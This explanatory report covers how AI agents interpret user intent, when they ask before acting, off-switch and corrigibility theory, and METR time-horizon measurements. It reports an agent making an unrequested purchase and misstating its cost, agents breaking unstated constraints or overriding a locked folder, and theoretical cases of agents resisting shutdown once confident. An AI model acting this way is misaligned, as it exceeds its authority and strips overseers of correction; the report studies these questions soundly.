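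This produced 32 responses, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53%). Shattuck discounted six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the expected action by coincidence. In the other three, the action was substantially different from the expected one, but the battalion commander thought it was broadly right. That leaves 11 out of 32, or 34% (Holder gives 32%, apparently a slip). If only the action matters, and not the reasoning, the three coincidental matches also count, which makes 14 out of 32, or 44%.

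Some of the company commanders had served under their battalion commander for a week and others for up to 21 months, but the longer relationships did not produce noticeably better matches. The successful company commanders referred specifically to the written intent, which the unsuccessful ones generally did not, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. In some cases the company commander and battalion commander disagreed about the meaning of a standard term such as "delay".

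The investigator chose situations that the plan did not cover, so the 34% is not a general rate at which people misunderstand intent. The sample is also small, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 52% even if all 32 responses were independent. A response could also differ from what the battalion commander expected and still serve the purpose, and the battalion commanders seem to have thought this happened in three cases.

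The study shows that a written purpose can leave a lot of room for disagreement, even between people with the same training and vocabulary. No machine took part, so the results cannot be used to predict how often an AI agent would match its user's intent. Designers could have an agent reread the intent whenever its plan fails, as the successful officers did, but the study did not test whether rereading caused their success.

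The content of the statement also matters. Holder describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues (2007) in which statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk and cost, led to more consistent interpretations and better adaptation than statements that prescribed particular courses of action. A user could apply this to the forty doubtful pairs by telling the agent that a wrong merge is much worse than a missed one. That instruction would cover the Reids and many other cases the user had never thought of.

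### Priorities and constraints as data

Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, tried to put an operator's priorities into a form that software can use. Schneider found that earlier research mostly covered what an operator intends to do, with little on how the operator wants it done. The proposed format combines a hierarchy of quality goals, which ranks the qualities the work should have, with a list of execution constraints.

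For the customer accounts, the quality goals might be, in order of priority, accuracy, leaving customers undisturbed, and speed. The constraints might be "send no email" and "delete nothing without a backup". The agent would use the ranking to choose among the actions that the constraints allow. The ranking can change while the constraints stay fixed. By Thursday evening, for example, the user might put speed ahead of leaving customers undisturbed.

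Schneider tested the first part with people operating simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The trials included events meant to shift the operators' priorities, and the operators ranked their quality goals at several points. An algorithm then estimated the rankings from mission data, with what Schneider calls "heuristically acceptable accuracy". The study did not try to estimate the constraints. A ranking also leaves out how much of one goal to give up for another, so an agent told only that accuracy comes before speed can't determine whether to spend an extra hour avoiding one wrong merge.

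McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, propose a language called RECITAL that joins intent to rules and delegated authority. In their example, a chief executive asks the head of human resources to hire an executive within two months and to present three candidates within 30 days. The intent and authority are clear, but the request omits the company's hiring rules because organisations normally define rules separately. McDermott and Folds consider this separation a common cause of failure in systems of control. The customer accounts have the same problem if the goal is in the user's command, the ban on unplanned emails is in a marketing policy, and the agent's authority is in the database's permission settings, because an agent that reads only the command will miss the ban.

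### What agents do when information is missing

Most users will not state their intent formally. To measure how much this matters, researchers take tasks that agents can often complete, remove some of the information, and compare the results. The experiments below mostly used models weaker than current ones, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute success rates.

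In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 reports of real software problems. Agents tried to fix each problem using the full report, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who had the full report. When the instructions required agents to consult this user, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of the success rate it had when given the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B achieved 54%. The models rarely consulted the user unless the instructions encouraged it. The shortened reports had fewer error messages and code snippets than the incomplete reports real users write, so the test was probably harder than ordinary use.

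In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from each task. They counted a task as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts. On 100 tasks that required various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time with full instructions, 47% of the time after the deletions, and 78% of the time after the deletions when it could question a simulated user. The drop is partly due to how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, since they selected half of the altered versions because agents had failed them in every trial. Randomly chosen omissions would presumably lower the success rate less.

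*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison of the effects of ambiguity and omission. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context (such as which files or data sources to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Huang and colleagues ran each version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in all.

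| Version of the task | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

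A missing goal usually leaves the work unfinished, which the user will notice. When constraints were missing, agents completed the task about as often as with full instructions, but every completed run broke a constraint. A user who checked only whether the accounts had been merged would see nothing wrong. This result can't be assumed to hold for all unstated constraints, because the test environments contained tools for reaching protected information, and some of the deleted restrictions, such as a ban on opening certain profiles, would be hard for anyone to guess. An agent is more likely to guess that a company wants a backup.

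The two studies seem to conflict on whether vague information is worse than none. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" could be particularly troublesome because they led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a complete gap might prompt a question. Huang and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often with missing information than with ambiguous information, whether it concerned the goal, context or constraints. One reason may be that nobody answered the agents' questions in their experiment. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success to 36.6% with a missing goal and 31.6% with an ambiguous one, making the ambiguous goal worse. Missing information would still have been worse for context and constraints. With missing constraints, the estimate rises only to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked about restrictions they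 had no reason to suspect.

Ambiguity about the target is especially dangerous when an agent can delete things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code, and let them act without anyone's confirmation. They worded each job in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far a mistake could spread.

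Among the runs in which agents acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more (safe success) fell from 67.9% when the request named a unique target to 8.6% when the description was vaguest. The share that touched a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the action did less harm, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent that guesses among several equally plausible targets will usually be wrong, so deciding to act was a more avoidable mistake than choosing the wrong target. The agents were hardly more cautious when the stakes were higher. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% of those where it would spread to shared systems. A user who wants account 4127 merged should therefore give its number.

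Users also change their minds during a conversation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks into dialogues in which the user revised or withdrew earlier requests. The agents' average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated information, because old requests kept influencing what the agents did. On a separate test, listing the requirements still in force before the agent responded raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A user who first asks for merges by email address and then says "by name and address instead" could benefit from seeing a short list of the current rules.

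In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction the same and changed the agent's surroundings. They began with a successful attempt at a task, identified something it had relied on, and altered that. For example, they might make a folder read-only where the agent had saved its work. They kept only the altered tasks that an agent could still solve in another way. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of 140 tasks, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a harder set of 87.

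When the instruction mentioned the change, the models recovered about 72% of the loss on the first set. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both noticed a change in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. A small model trained partly on altered tasks solved 27.6% of new ones, compared with 11.1% for the same model trained only on ordinary tasks.

These scores reward an agent for finding another way to finish, and Singh and colleagues cite restoring write access to the read-only folder as an example of successful adaptation. Restoring access is right if the folder became read-only by accident. But if someone locked the customer database to prepare for an audit, an agent that unlocked it to finish merging accounts would be overriding that person's decision. An agent that knows only that its last command failed can't tell these situations apart,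 so it needs to find out who made the change and why.

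## When a system should stop and ask

The user can often explain in a few seconds why a folder is locked, or whether Anna and Tom Reid need separate accounts. But an agent that asked about everything it was unsure of would hand most of the work back to the user. Whether to ask depends on how much of the user's time and attention the question would take, how likely a mistake is, and how much harm it would do.

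### Weighing a question against a mistake

Suppose an agent's leading interpretation of a command is wrong with probability *q*. Acting on a wrong interpretation causes a loss *C*, and asking causes a loss *A*, mostly of the user's time. The expected loss from acting without asking is *qC*. If the answer is certain to show which interpretation is correct, the loss from asking is only *A*, so the agent should ask when *qC* is greater than *A*.

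Suppose a wrong merge costs $2,000, because staff have to separate two order histories and placate two customers, and interrupting the user costs $20. The break-even point is a 1% chance that the merge is wrong. At 5%, going ahead costs $100 on average, so the agent should ask. At 0.5%, going ahead costs $10 on average, so it should proceed.

An irreversible action raises *C*. If there is no backup and losing the records would cost the company $50,000, the break-even point falls to 0.04%, so an agent that is 99.5% sure should still ask. If the user can undo a merge with one click, *C* might be only $5, and the agent should not ask however unsure it is. The calculation is least useful for disasters because it averages over many commands. A company that would not survive losing its database therefore has reason to require approval for some actions, whatever the agent's estimate.

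The agent also has to estimate *q*, the chance of a wrong merge, and underestimating it can cost more than overestimating it. If the agent estimates 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, it merges without asking and loses $100 on average, where a question would have cost $20. If it estimates 5% when the true figure is 0.5%, it spends $20 on a question to avoid an average loss of $10. Overconfidence wastes $80 per pair in this example and underconfidence only $10, so an agent whose confidence nobody has checked should lean towards asking.

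A system can also do nothing, rather than act or ask. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, included this option in the rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program from the late 1990s that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted its help, then did nothing below one threshold, acted above a higher one, and asked in between. Similarly, if leaving a real duplicate in the database costs $50, the agent should leave a pair of accounts alone when it is less than 40% sure that both belong to one person, merge them when it is more than 99% sure, and otherwise ask.

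Horvitz also recommended doing less when uncertain. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user finish. The accounts agent could similarly link two similar accounts without merging them. It could also group its questions. If each of the forty doubtful pairs has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $10 per pair, too little to justify a $20 question about any one of them. But the total expected loss is $400, so it is worth asking one question that settles how to treat all forty.

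### How much an answer is worth

Many answers resolve only part of the agent's uncertainty, so decision theorists compare the best action the agent could choose after hearing the answer with the best it could choose now. The expected improvement is called the value of information, and the agent should ask if it outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had language models make this calculation. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, predicts the likely answers to several questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve its choice. One test combined two guessing games, in which naming the right animal earned one point and naming the right disease earned ten. An agent that asks until it is 90% confident treats the two games alike, although the disease justifies more questions. Across four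 kinds of task and a range of penalties for asking, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also takes into account that the user may correct a mistake without being asked. In a simulated kitchen, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the method asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more.

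Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. They asked very few questions at high reasoning effort, apparently because they used the extra effort to compose an answer. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and a real user may not notice a mistake in time to correct it, especially if the agent merged the accounts overnight.

An answer also loses value as work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld a piece of information from agents and supplied it at a chosen point in the task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned a missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as when they never learned it (40%). Information about missing inputs, such as which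 data source to use, was still useful later in the task, but agents that received it nine tenths of the way through succeeded less often than agents that never did (25% against 33%). The samples were small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 choose when to ask, and none asked about goals early enough. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, but its first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The accounts agent should find out what counts as a duplicate before its first merge, because if it gets the answer after a thousand merges, it has to review them all.

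### The off-switch game

A user may also want to stop an agent that has not asked anything. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to allow this. In the game, a robot can act immediately and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

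Suppose the accounts agent estimates a 60% chance that merging a group of accounts would be worth $100 to the user and a 40% chance that it would do $80 of harm. The user knows which is true.

| What the agent does | If merging helps (60%) | If merging harms (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges without waiting | +$100 | −$80 | +$28 |
| Leaves the accounts alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proposes the merge and waits | +$100 | $0 | +$60 |

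Waiting is worth $32 more than the next best choice, because the user stops the merge exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person decides rationally, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The game includes no cost for interrupting the person, but in this example waiting would still be the best choice if an interruption cost $20.

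The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth about $51, which is still more than $28. But if the agent is 95% sure that the merge would help, merging immediately is worth $91 on average and waiting only about $85, so the agent does better to ignore its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the person is partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

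An agent made as uncertain as possible would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person cannot override an agent that has chosen to act, so safety depends on whether the agent asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds that the agent may know how good its proposal is when the person does not.

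### Wrong beliefs about the user

The off-switch result assumes that the agent has sound beliefs about what its user might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programming error makes them unsound. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the game, in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them.)

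In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to gain 2 points or lose 50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the system calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 points. The faulty system's uncertainty does not make it defer to the person, because both figures are better than 1. It takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, and it ignores an order to shut down because shutting down is worth 0 points.

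Carey then considers a system that must obey the shutdown order, whatever it believes. The person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 points on average. But the danger returns if the system can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works. Carey concludes that designers should look for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified component, so that safety does not require the system's entire model of human preferences to be correct.

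*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward can satisfy all five standard criteria for corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction. It proposes separate objectives instead, ranked so that the system considers safety before the task.

A second objection, the problem of fully updated deference, concerns what happens as the agent learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between two research groups, Stuart Russell's CHAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky's MIRI. CHAI hopes that uncertainty about human preferences will make machines defer to people. MIRI objects that a machine can lose its uncertainty by studying people, and then has no reason to defer. Suppose the accounts agent reads years of the user's messages and becomes 99.9% sure that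 the merge would help. Waiting for approval is now worth only 8 cents, which is less than the expected loss from a user who wrongly rejects one good merge in a thousand.

If the 99.9% is accurate, the user loses almost nothing when the agent stops waiting, but if the agent has learned the wrong lesson from the messages, the user loses the chance to correct it. An agent that foresees how much it will learn may even have a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can act on that knowledge later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, but they noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

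Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that started with reasonable beliefs and learned correctly would resist its user only when that was best for the user. On this view, the real difficulty is the one Carey identified, that an agent's initial beliefs may rule out the truth. Critics can accept this and still object, because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got those beliefs wrong. A more modest defence is that uncertainty is a useful stopgap while machines still have a lot to learn about what people want. This seems reasonable for an agent that is unsure whether customers mind being emailed, but it doesn't protect against an agent that is confidently mistaken.

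### Checking confidence against past cases

Designers can use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide when an agent should ask, without having to trust the agent's stated confidence. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The robot's language model lists four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability.

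To decide which of these options to consider, the designers first collect a calibration set of 400 example situations for which they know the right action. Each example's score is one minus the probability the model assigned to the right action, so a high score means the model did badly. The designers then choose a target, such as being right 85% of the time, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. With 400 examples and that target, the basic method uses the 341st score as its threshold.

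If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain, so it asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that option remains, so it acts.

The method works because a new situation, if it comes from the same source as the examples, is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Its score therefore has about an 85% chance of being no higher than the 341st, in which case the robot keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but with a worse model the robot keeps more options and so asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in one test, the robot needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model, but it still met the target.

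For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. They also made the threshold slightly stricter to be 99% confident of reaching the promised success rate with a particular calibration set.

The guarantee is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks. If the robot asks about 70 commands out of 100 and fails at 15, it meets an 85% target even if all 15 failures are among the 30 commands it carried out without asking. Half of its unassisted actions would then be wrong. The guarantee also counts every failure equally, whether the robot picks the wrong fruit or microwaves a metal bowl. Designers who want to account for the stakes have to set stricter targets for more dangerous actions.

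Ren and colleagues' success rates are now mainly of historical interest because they come from old language models. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 trials but asked for help in 92% of them. Without help, it completed 38%.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions a system asks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds the calibration procedure into the model's training, so that the model learns to rule out more options, and reports substantially fewer requests for help. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other successors. One, for web agents, combines uncertainty about single steps with uncertainty about the whole task. Another separates ambiguous commands from difficult ones, which is useful because a user can easily say which bowl they meant but may be unable to help with a hard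 task.

All of these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. An agent calibrated on a shop's customer accounts might fall well short of its target on a hospital's patient records. Ren and colleagues also assumed that the person answers correctly, the robot's description of the scene is accurate, and the robot can carry out the action it chooses.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) quantifies the loss for a related use of the method. If no event's probability differs by more than 10 percentage points between the old and new cases, the guarantee weakens by at most 10 points, for example from 85% to 75%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a version that keeps its full guarantee for any change up to a chosen size. But someone has to choose that size, which can't be calculated for a kind of command that users have not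 yet thought of giving.

The system can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the safety margins changes how the machines behave, which may invalidate the guarantee used to set those margins. Similarly, if an office agent rarely asks questions, its users might start writing shorter commands, which would make the calibration examples out of date.

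### An unconfirmed purchase

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf, was meant to ask for approval before "any significant action", such as submitting an order, according to the launch announcement quoted by Futurism. It would also hand control back to the user when it got stuck, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*.

In a Washington Post column reprinted by the NZ Herald, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator in 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to grocery delivery services so that Operator could search them, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart instead. He left his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app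 alerted him to a purchase.

Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip, a priority fee and other charges. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the total as $31.43, though Operator reported $19.68 to Fowler. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was working on stricter confirmation requirements.

A single incident does not show how often Operator skipped a confirmation, but the decision to ask should have been easy in this case. If the attention needed for a confirmation is worth a dollar to the user and an unwanted order costs about $31, the agent should ask whenever there is more than a 3% chance that the user does not want the order. Fowler had requested only a search. Operator may have badly misjudged that chance or never considered it, and it is unclear from public accounts which happened. Nor was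 it stuck, which would have given it a reason to hand back control. If Fowler's bank had required him to approve the payment on his phone, the order would have stopped there, whatever Operator had inferred about his wishes.

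## How reliably AI agents carry out long commands

An agent that understands its command and asks when it should must still do the work without a serious mistake. This is harder when the command takes more actions to carry out. Cleaning up a customer database may take thousands of actions, and an agent can get nearly all of them right and still leave the database broken.

### How small errors add up

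Suppose that moving the customer database to a new system takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and that each step has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The whole job then succeeds with probability *p*<sup>100</sup>, and a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes only 37% of 100-step jobs. To complete 99% of them, it has to get about 99.99% of steps right.

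| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that every mistake is final, but agents can often notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes, the chance of failing at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes completes 61% of 100-step jobs. Repairing nine in ten raises that to 90%. Backing up the database makes more mistakes repairable.

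The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but real ones tend to cluster. An agent might misunderstand one job in 100 and get every step of that job wrong, but make no other mistakes. It would still get 99% of steps right on average, but it would complete 99% of jobs instead of the 37% expected if mistakes were independent. For the same average error rate, clustered mistakes make a flawless run more likely and a bad run worse.

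Clustering also makes checks less useful. Suppose a second agent reviews the work and misses one mistake in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the first agent's mistakes, the review removes 90% of those mistakes. But if both agents treat any two accounts with the same surname and postcode as one customer, the second will approve every wrong merge that the first makes for that reason.

Some long commands consist of many independent short tasks. An agent that gets 99.9% of merges right has only a 14% chance of completing 2,000 merges without a mistake, but on average it gets just two wrong, and the user can correct those without redoing the other 1,998. Mistakes do the most damage when later steps build on them, as can happen when an agent changes how a database stores addresses and then rewrites every program that reads them.

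### Measuring tasks in human hours

Two agents may divide the same job into very different numbers of steps, so researchers need another measure of length. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would be expected to succeed at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

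METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

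*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the length of the task, *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the same curve gives 80%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Repetition doesn't make a task longer either. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits easily into independent pieces. Merging 2,000 pairs of accounts is therefore a short task. Finding out why the database keeps producing duplicates could be a long one, because each fix may reveal a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

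An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Failures evidently depend a lot on the task, so a command that fails once will often fail again when repeated.

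### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, introduced a suite of 228 tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. On 3 March METR corrected a regularisation error in its curve fitting, so the January figures are no longer exact. Two days later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

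The interval is so wide because the suite contains few tasks hard enough for such a model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR can use the suite to show that a newer model exceeds 16 hours, but not by how much.

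Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, the figures were 59 and 15 minutes. Both pairs come from METR's older task suite. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar ratio, its 80% horizon would be two to three hours. This is a rough guess, because it applies a ratio from older models to a very uncertain 50% horizon of 12 hours.

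METR is more confident about the rate of growth. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and on the newer suite the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested whether these results hold given the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so an agent with a stated horizon of ten hours might have one of four hours or of 23. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

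Doubling an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

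METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary commands, since each is self-contained, precisely specified and scorable by a program. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors because they had as little background knowledge as the agents. An employee who already knows the customer database might do a "two-hour" task in much less time.

Automatic scoring can also overstate how well agents perform. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on problems from real software projects. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, none was good enough to use without changes. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the test shows that a result can pass automatic checks and still need work from a person.

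On 20 November 2026 METR published a new set of evaluations, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. A command such as "Find out why customers keep opening second accounts" calls for similar judgement, and a time horizon measured on coding tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent would carry it out.

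### From 50% to 99%

Few people would let an agent rewrite their customer database if it had a 50% chance of failure. They would want to know the longest task it completes 99% of the time, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants a figure has to extrapolate well beyond the range where the data are good, and the answer depends heavily on the curve they choose.

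The simplest choice comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord borrowed an idea from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is

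*P*(success) = 0.5<sup>*t* / *T*<sub>50</sub></sup>

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This helps explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

A constant hazard rate works like the *p*<sup>*n*</sup> formula but doesn't require defining a step. It gives the same chance of success whether someone describes an hour's work as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks, provided every part must succeed. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The fit suggested to Ord that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

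The formula gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as *T*<sub>50</sub> multiplied by ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 99% horizon is therefore about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes or less.

People succeeded at long tasks more often than this curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but in METR's data the rate was more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each of them had a constant hazard rate, because the most able would still often succeed at the longest tasks.

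In February 2026 Ord changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used the Weibull distribution, a common extension of the constant-hazard model. It adds a number, *k*, to the formula:

*P*(success) = 0.5<sup>(*t* / *T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If *k* is more than 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, as it does for a machine that wears out. If *k* is less than 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

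For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate gives an agent a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon, and a lower one on shorter tasks, than a constant hazard rate would. If *k* is 0.6, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would complete 20% of 40-hour tasks instead of 6%, but 84% of one-hour tasks instead of 93%. The table shows how this changes the horizons at which the agent reaches various success rates.

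| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard rate | Longest task, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
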